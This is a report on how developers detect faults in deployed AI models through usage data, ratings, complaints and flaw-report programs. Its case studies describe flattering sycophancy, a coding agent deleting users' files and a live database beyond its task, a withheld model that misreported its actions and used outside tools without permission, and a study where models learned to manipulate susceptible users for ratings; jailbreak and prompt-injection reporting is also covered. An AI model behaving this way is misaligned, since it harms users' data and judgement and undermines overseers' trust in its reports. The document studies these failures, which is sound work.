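Anthropic made an early economic use of this data in February 2025, when it took about a million conversations from seven days and kept those about work (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said that a carmaker knows how fast its new car can go, but an AI company doesn't know everything a system it releases can do.

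*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) is the clearest case of a study that changed a model. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in about 38,000 of them people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automated grader checked these for sycophancy, such as agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic decided to work on relationships, which accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

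The researchers then looked for what triggered Claude's sycophancy. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic twice as often when they did (18% compared with 9%). Anthropic wrote artificial scenarios containing the same kinds of pressure and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had already been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships.

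Many other things changed between those models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. It does say that the research shaped the training. It also acted quickly, publishing the results on April 30, at most two months after the conversations. Anthropic already knew that its models could be sycophantic, but it learned where the problem was concentrated and what provoked it. It responded with a fix to the product and a plan for new tests on high-stakes questions in areas such as law, parenting, health and finance. It did not announce a new rule for launches or a revised estimate of risk.

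A larger study three months earlier, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), had less visible consequences. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12–19, 2025, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or scripted the user's messages to a partner. Distortion of beliefs was the most common severe form, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

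That figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. The classifier came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe counts as a success. Moderate distortion of beliefs was about five times as common as severe distortion. If the classifier mistook one in ten moderate cases for severe ones, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe count.

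Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. They couldn't tell whether the models, the users, or the kinds of conversations people submitted had changed, so the trend is weak evidence about the models. In its summary of the study, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggested studying behavior at the user level to design better safeguards, but did not announce a specific change.

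Other studies mostly described how people used AI systems and reported reassuring rates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which customers use to build Claude into their own software, and about 500,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard. Anthropic recommended that developers invest in monitoring after release, but announced no change to any specific test or safeguard of its own. Later that year, it studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people to see whether users without coding experience could direct the agent through complex work.

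In October, Anthropic reported on 250,000 conversations from one week as groundwork for its election safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the estimate to more than twice as high. That would still be very low, but five conversations are too few to show reliably whether abuse rises as an election approaches.

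Anthropic's research team says in *Societal Impacts* that it uses its findings to change Claude's behavior, create new evaluations and improve products. Outsiders can check this only where the company publishes how it used a finding, as it did for personal guidance. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports researchers' complaints that AI companies release only the usage data they want the public to see. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, points out that no independent source can corroborate that data.

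As a partial exception, Anthropic began a pilot in spring 2026 that let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only aggregated results. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but it could not block a finding for being inconvenient. When categories in the results revealed violations of its usage rules, Anthropic passed the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, as it does with its internal studies.

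The pilot also exposed a problem with studying conversations that researchers can't read. A badly worded question can sort the conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers can't open a few to check. Anthropic's staff deal with this by refining their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead tested theirs on WildChat, the public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

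### From a measurement to a decision

A developer can measure a behavior accurately and still have no agreed way to act on the result. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe wanted "deviation thresholds", or departures from an established baseline that would trigger a review or a correction. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly. Before it found a sycophancy rate of 25%, Anthropic did not say what rate would be acceptable. Its decision to retrain therefore shows that it disliked the result, but not how far the result was from what it had expected.

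Developers also have trouble checking a deployed system's outputs because, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, correct labels often arrive late, are expensive or don't exist. In the spreadsheet case, the user's data loss showed that the output was wrong. People can't review conversations as fast as models produce them, so developers use other models as judges, but the workshops did not settle how to combine automated judgments with human ones.

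Information about usage is also often split between companies. A developer may not know how a business uses its model unless that business monitors the use and shares what it learns. Privacy promises to business customers can prevent this sharing, and employees sometimes use personal accounts that their employers can't monitor. Participants added that companies have little incentive to report incidents, that thorough monitoring is expensive, and that competition rewards speed. Some thought developers should make better use of the telemetry they already have. They also warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful rather than where the problem is likely to be.

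These are practitioners' opinions, taken from notes and sorted into themes by two reviewers. They show what people in the field find difficult, but not how often each difficulty has stopped a developer from acting. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before most of the studies by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What telemetry misses

The most obvious gap in usage data is users who don't let a developer use their data to improve its models. Sheahan's study, like OpenAI's simulations, left them out. Anthropic gives consumers a similar choice and, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude even when the user has otherwise agreed. It may still analyze conversations that its systems flag for safety review, so opting out of training doesn't necessarily hide a conversation from the people who look for violations of its rules.

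When some users opt out of data collection, the error in a measured fault rate depends on how much they differ from the users who remain. If a fifth of users opt out and meet a fault twice as often as everyone else, the true overall rate is only 1.2 times the measured one. But if people mostly opt out because they discuss illness, legal trouble or other private matters, the data could contain almost no examples of a fault specific to those subjects.

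Business traffic is a larger gap because companies give agents access to valuable systems. Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations, as did Anthropic in its study of personal guidance. When Anthropic examines its API traffic, it can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so it sees individual actions without the sequence around them. It also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place. It believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests.

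Anthropic tried to see more of this traffic, then made some concessions to its customers. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, which a monitor can't connect if it discards each exchange immediately after checking it. The company therefore began keeping data for 30 days with the model Claude Fable 5. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the model difficult to use on those terms. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still search the traffic for serious misuse, but the flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

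Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the change as backing away after pushback, and notes that OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retention a month earlier. The new arrangement may catch as much misuse as the old one, but Anthropic could learn less from it, because the customer's staff investigate each flag and Anthropic may never hear what they found.

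Developers can miss rare failures even in a very large sample. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would be expected to appear only once or twice in the 1.5 million that Sharma and colleagues examined. The researchers could count it if they already had a classifier for it. Otherwise, they would notice it only if it formed a cluster, and the software in Anthropic's agent study automatically dropped clusters with too few tool calls or customers, to protect privacy. The same failure would happen about a hundred times a day in a service with a hundred million daily conversations, the size that Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration.

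Logs don't record reasoning that a model doesn't write down. If a coding agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, and its written reasoning mentions the unfinished step, a grader can tell a knowingly false report from an honest mistake. Otherwise, the two may look identical. Rao and colleagues note early successes in monitoring written reasoning, but they add that researchers haven't yet settled how best to build the monitors. They list deceptive behavior by models as a separate barrier.

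Much of the harm from a conversation happens after it ends. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had taken actions through Claude that they later regretted in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher. Usage data shows these outcomes only if the user returns and mentions them. If someone sends a message that Claude drafted, regrets it and never comes back, the record looks like a successful request for help with writing, and the recipient may not use Claude at all.

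## User ratings and complaints

Users may complain to a developer about harm that doesn't show up in usage data. They rate single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write to support desks, and post on forums and social media. Developers use the ratings to measure how good a model is and to train the next one. OpenAI did both with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and had to start withdrawing it four days after the rollout began.

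### How a thumbs-up became a training reward

In post-training, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward answers that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In its May 2 account, OpenAI said the April update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Users don't rate answers during this training, so a developer would normally train another model to predict their ratings and use the predictions as scores, though OpenAI didn't describe that step.

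The new signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, because people give it to pleasant answers as well as correct ones. The ratings, the changes to memory and the use of fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

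In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have 0.3 times the weight of the primary signal, the honest answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. If they have 0.6 times the weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. Suppose two changes each have the same effect as adding 0.3 to the weight of ratings, starting from zero. A team that tests them one at a time will find nothing wrong with either, and the flattering answer will win only when the team combines them.

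### From the A/B test to the rollback

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested the best few on real users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The ChatGPT team already treated the rate of return as an important measure of success.

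These results were less informative than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups and then tested it partly by counting them. A model trained that way should do well on such a test whether it has become more useful or only more flattering, so the likelihood ratio (in the earlier example's terms) is near one.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI's managers launched the update because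 the users who had tried it liked it. If the managers had been told specifically that the model flattered people, and not just that it felt slightly off, they had less excuse for overruling the warning.

The rest happened within nine days:

- On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI started the rollout. It finished on Friday, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality.
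- Over the weekend the company watched early usage and user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly.
- On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.
- Later that week it published a first, short explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This put the blame on too much attention to short-term feedback.
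- On Friday, May 2, it published the longer account, in which it described the reward signal, admitted that it had overruled its testers, and promised to let behavioral problems block a launch.

User feedback helped cause the fault and also exposed it. OpenAI could see from ratings whether people liked an answer, but it learned what was wrong from complaints. Users complained that ChatGPT was calling people geniuses, and that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Someone whom a chatbot calls a genius may enjoy it and cannot easily find out that it calls everybody a genius. The pattern becomes obvious once many people post their conversations in public. This plausibly explains why the public noticed a problem that the A/B test did not reveal, but the people complaining were also ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the typical user may have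 gone on liking HH.

Some sycophancy remained after the rollback, which restored a version from late March called GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of those. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI had also received an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that this "got it on our radar". At the time, the investigations team was looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, not users in distress. OpenAI's first mitigation came about two days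 after the complaints about HH, but nearly four weeks, at minimum, after the March emails.

The fault was foreseeable. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behavior for ChatGPT to avoid and was already working on a test for it, which it then sped up and added to its launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI also promised an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback before a launch, and release notes that list known limitations even for small updates. Of the four levels of response, OpenAI went as far as a new test and a changed rule, but it did not publish a revised estimate of risk.

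### Why ratings underestimate risk

In its first account, OpenAI proposed correcting the mistake by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with answers that please users at first and disappoint them later. It wouldn't help much if users stay pleased, and HH had done well on daily return, a measure that already reflects more than users' first reactions.

Usage data can also mislead developers. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way,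 a company that treats frequent use as a sign of success will rate its product most successful with the users who are, on average, doing worst.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive for better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. A developer would have trouble noticing this, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none with a susceptible user, and the average rating would look fine. Simulated users are only a rough guide to how many real people would fall for such tactics.

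*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, also examined user ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions than to conversations in general. Approval was below average where there were signs that people had acted on distorted values or regretted what they had done. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect delusions, since people who believe something false don't know to report it.

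Ratings work better when a developer uses them to decide what to test. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports running the new models on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measured whether a model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Some of the drop in repeated errors may come from how OpenAI selected the conversations. Each contained a particular mistake by an older model, and a different model would tend to make different mistakes even if it were no more accurate. The slight drop in overall errors is therefore probably the better guide to accuracy.

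Complaints can also push a developer in the wrong direction. GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them because, he said, the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues. Customers would soon be able to choose a friendlier personality. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI may still have applied its new sycophancy test strictly, since a usage target doesn't determine which models are launched, but the incentive that had favored HH had returned within six months.

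### Complaints that Anthropic's tests did not explain

Complaints are much harder to use when a fault affects some users some of the time than when, as with GPT-4o, one conspicuous update changes the model for everyone at once. In early August 2025, some people began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, the company at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from the normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs.

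The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, 2025). The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally made the models produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code. It affected two Opus models from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The third was a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

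The early reports didn't settle anything because a small rise in complaints is hard to tell from normal variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service normally receives 1,000 complaints about quality a day, give or take 100, and that one in a hundred affected users complains. A fault that affects 10,000 people would add 100 complaints, which is within the normal range, while one that affects 100,000 would double the total and be obvious. A specific symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer, would stand out much sooner because users rarely report it otherwise. Anthropic rolled back the setting that caused those characters eight days after introducing it. It fixed the routing error on September 4, about a month after the first complaints, and finished rolling out that fix by September 18.

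*A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the routing error was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A few people could therefore have a consistently bad experience while others using the same model noticed nothing. An average over all users would not show this difference.

Anthropic's evaluations had not captured what users were describing. The company added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers. Privacy rules caused some of the delay because they limit when Anthropic's engineers can look at conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. So a complaint with the conversation attached was much more useful to the engineers than a general complaint on social media.

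Seven months later, on April 23, 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem, about its coding agent, Claude Code. On March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting extremely long for answers, and internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. It had also introduced a caching bug on March 26, which it fixed on April 10. On April 16 it told the model to be less wordy, but it withdrew the instruction on April 20 after finding that it made the model's code worse.

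Anthropic wrote that it began investigating in early March, but that the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation and that neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. It had written almost exactly the same about August. According to InfoQ (2026), this happened because staff were using different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the change of instructions.

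Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing the code first. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in her report, but that the symptoms she described match it closely. Coding agents keep logs on the user's side, so a customer with enough logs can count how often something happened before and after a certain date, which ordinary complaints don't do.

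Anthropic seems to have taken complaints seriously sooner the second time. In 2025 it waited until late August to investigate reports from early August, while in 2026 it began investigating within days or weeks of the first change. But its first fix came about five weeks after that change, and its evaluations failed again despite the improvements it had promised. Anthropic now says more of its staff will use the exact public build, and that it will run a broader set of tests for every system prompt change and release changes gradually.

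Anthropic's decision to lower the reasoning effort is the best example of a corrected belief. Anthropic had measured the loss and judged it to be small, but changed its mind because users found the loss larger than it had appeared in tests. The other faults were accidents that nobody at Anthropic had judged acceptable.

### The files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026. The next day, the investor and entrepreneur Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that a sub-agent misread the setting for his home directory during a cleanup and ran a command that permanently deletes a folder and everything in it. Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a live database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol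 Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the model said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Another developer, Joey Kudish, recovered his files from backups but thought that Sol needed toning down.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, responded by July 16 in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". Most often, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without the sandbox that confines it or the automatic review of risky actions. The model would try to redefine the home directory as a temporary one, make an "honest mistake", and delete the real one. Sottiaux said this happened extremely rarely. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that he promised new developer instructions for the model, more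 guidance toward safer permission modes, additional safeguards in the surrounding software, and a detailed postmortem.

OpenAI had described this kind of behavior before the public release. At the US government's request, it started with a limited preview for trusted partners, and it published a system card with the preview. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, dates that card to two weeks before the public release and quotes its warning that the model could be careless with destructive actions beyond the scope of its task. In the July card, as the section on forecasts described, OpenAI predicted more severe unauthorized actions than under GPT-5.5 and included the deletion of the wrong virtual machines.

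The complaints therefore mostly confirmed what OpenAI already believed. It expected the model to do destructive things rarely, but more often than its predecessor, and users found that it sometimes did them. The number of reports is also consistent with that expectation. If Codex carried out a million tasks a day and destroyed something valuable in one of every million, users would suffer about one loss a day, and a few would post about it. Outsiders can't use the complaints to check OpenAI's estimate much more closely than that, because they don't know how many tasks went well, and OpenAI published no rate for the deletions.

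The complaints did add information about the cause. In the system card, OpenAI mostly attributed misalignment in coding to overeagerness and to assuming that anything the user hasn't forbidden is allowed. Kudish's complaint fits that description. Shumer's loss looks more like a slip, in which the model had permission to delete a temporary folder and deleted the wrong one. Checking the target before deleting would prevent such a slip, while making the model more cautious about permission might not.

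They may also have changed OpenAI's view of one of its own precautions. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful about overwriting users' work. It trained GPT-5.6 to be as careful "without relying on extra cautious prompting", so that the model could work more independently. In OpenAI's test, Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwriting, but matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. A week after the release, OpenAI was changing the instructions again. The new ones probably restored some of the old caution. If they did, OpenAI had concluded that training alone was not enough.

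Average ratings can be a poor guide to whether an agent should ask users for permission. Suppose unnecessary requests for permission annoy users in 5% of tasks, and the agent wipes a disk in one task in a million. For every thumbs-down over a wiped disk, there could be up to 50,000 over unnecessary requests. A developer that goes by the total will remove the requests.

Users had also reported deletions before July. A user's complaint from March 2026, reposted by longform.social, lists an older Codex model's unprompted attempt to delete an entire system in September 2025, the deletion of 6 GB of unrelated files in October, and two reports in March of deletions of about 370 GB and 700 GB. These claims are unverified, and some concern different software. If they are roughly right, users had been reporting the same kind of loss for ten months before Shumer's post, which drew 4.5 million views,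 so the post's publicity may have mattered more than the information in it.

OpenAI probably fixed the file-deletion bug in Codex by changing the product around the model. Codex was still using the July version of Sol on August 6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that month's updates. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a trade briefing, reported on August 20 that OpenAI had patched the bug. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions, including ones that cause data loss. OpenAI doesn't attribute the improvement to the complaints, and it had already called the behavior a major focus of research when it released Sol.

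The five dates for these cases are as follows:

| Case | First signal | Awareness | First mitigation | Change of process | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Emails in March; complaints about HH from April 25 | April 27 | April 27 | Announced May 2 | Week of April 28 |
| Claude, 2025 | Early August | Late August | September 2 | Announced September 17 | September 17 |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Early March | Investigation from early March | April 7 | Announced April 23 | April 23 |
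| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Internal tests; users from July 10 | Before release | Announced by July 16 | None tied to the deletions | Warning in late June; deletions by July 16 |

Developers took anywhere from hours to about a month to mitigate a problem once they knew about it, and most of the difference came from how easily they could locate the fault. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update before it understood what was wrong with it. Anthropic had several overlapping faults in both years and had to find each one before repairing it.

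### Whether behavior can now stop a launch

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of behavioral problems, sixteen months after promising that such problems could block a launch. The model was due in October and, according to the Wall Street Journal, had improved on laziness, the tendency to give up on a task too early. But Pearl (2026), citing the newspaper in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that it had regressed in two respects. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would push ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations on these points, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':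 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

This is good evidence that the rule has changed. Under its practice in the spring of 2025, OpenAI would probably have released a more capable model with a worse deception score. Because the numbers looked bad, though, this case doesn't test the hardest part of the promise, which was to block a launch on the testers' unease alone when the numbers look good.

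Coverage of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't credit outside feedback. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the findings to internal testing, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards. User complaints in July about an agent that went beyond what they had asked for may have had an indirect influence, but the break-in at Hugging Face that month could equally have made OpenAI stricter.

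OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before news of the cancellation, so its customers already had a recent model to use. Holding back GPT-5.6 in July would have meant withholding a whole new model family. OpenAI released that family despite predicting more severe unauthorized actions, and less than twelve weeks later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly over a similar fault. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the second model was much worse or the company had become less willing to accept the risk.

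## Bug bounties and outside flaw reports

Most of the people who complained about GPT-4o or Codex had run into a fault by accident. A report from someone who went looking for a flaw should be much easier to act on than a thumbs-down, but it must pass through several stages. The finder chooses a channel, the recipient checks whether the flaw is in scope, someone reproduces it and rates its severity, engineers fix it, and eventually the finder or the developer discloses it. A report that fails early may never reach anyone who judges how risky the model is, and even a report that leads to a fix may not change that judgment.

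### Finding a channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies.

Most policies that covered AI flaws accepted reports of model extraction (90%), which means copying a model by questioning it, and prompt injection (71%), in which text planted by an outsider hijacks a model. Far fewer accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%), which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, or hallucinations (17%). Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned the safety of what models produce, so the programs are least open to reports of the flaws that most often cause such incidents. Refusing reports of hallucinations makes some sense, since every developer knows that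 its models hallucinate and one more example adds little. But programs may also turn away someone who finds a new kind of harmful answer.

In the FLARE-AI study, published in June 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several cybersecurity bodies, as well as public databases of AI incidents. Only three let the person who found a flaw stay anonymous, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use for a particular flaw.

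The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for a database run by MITRE, an American non-profit. A short form attracts more reports, but developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the product the finder used to reach it, and the finder's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. An engineer who receives such a report may test the wrong version, see nothing unusual and close the case.

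Google defines the scope of its AI reward program in detail. The program covers attacks on privacy and security, including prompt injection and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Google distinguishes four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three, and it sends reports of prohibited content to separate channels. Its report form also asks whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first, but only one other form in the survey includes the question.

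Many flaws affect several companies' models, so someone who wants to alert all of them has to fill in several forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Their remedy is FLARE-AI, a single form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It can send a machine-readable report to every developer and coordinating body the user selects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and one of its authors works at Google. The companies' involvement doesn't seem to have narrowed its scope, because FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw. However, developers don't have to act on the reports they receive. Researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up repairs.

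### Reproducing a flaw and rating its severity

OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. A reported prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time to be accepted. This threshold lets staff confirm a report quickly, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in ten would still hijack about a hundred of every thousand agents exposed to it.

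The program excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report in April 2025 that ChatGPT had begun to flatter everyone would probably not have earned a reward, because no single step would have fixed this tendency and the harm would have been hard to demonstrate.

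A developer may be unable to confirm a reported flaw even when it is clearly in scope. SecurityWeek describes how Anthropic checked a researcher's public claim to have bypassed the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. The company concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards. If those findings were right, Anthropic had no reason to change its estimate of the safeguards. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's findings, because only Anthropic can search its logs.

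The most consequential dispute over severity began on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, someone had apparently reported a possible jailbreak to the government. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order and judged the technique narrow and the results minor, since other companies' public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

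Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, agreed that Fable was doing normal defensive work, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had given her the report but wasn't paying her. On the public evidence, Anthropic's severity rating is more convincing, although the government's letter didn't detail its concern.

Anthropic had publicly called the finding minor, but it fixed the problem anyway. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were back by July 1, and that Fable 5 had a new classifier (a program that screens for harmful exchanges) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is an unusually clear case of a developer fixing a flaw without changing its beliefs, because Anthropic had a strong reason to block the technique if that helped get its models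 back on the market.

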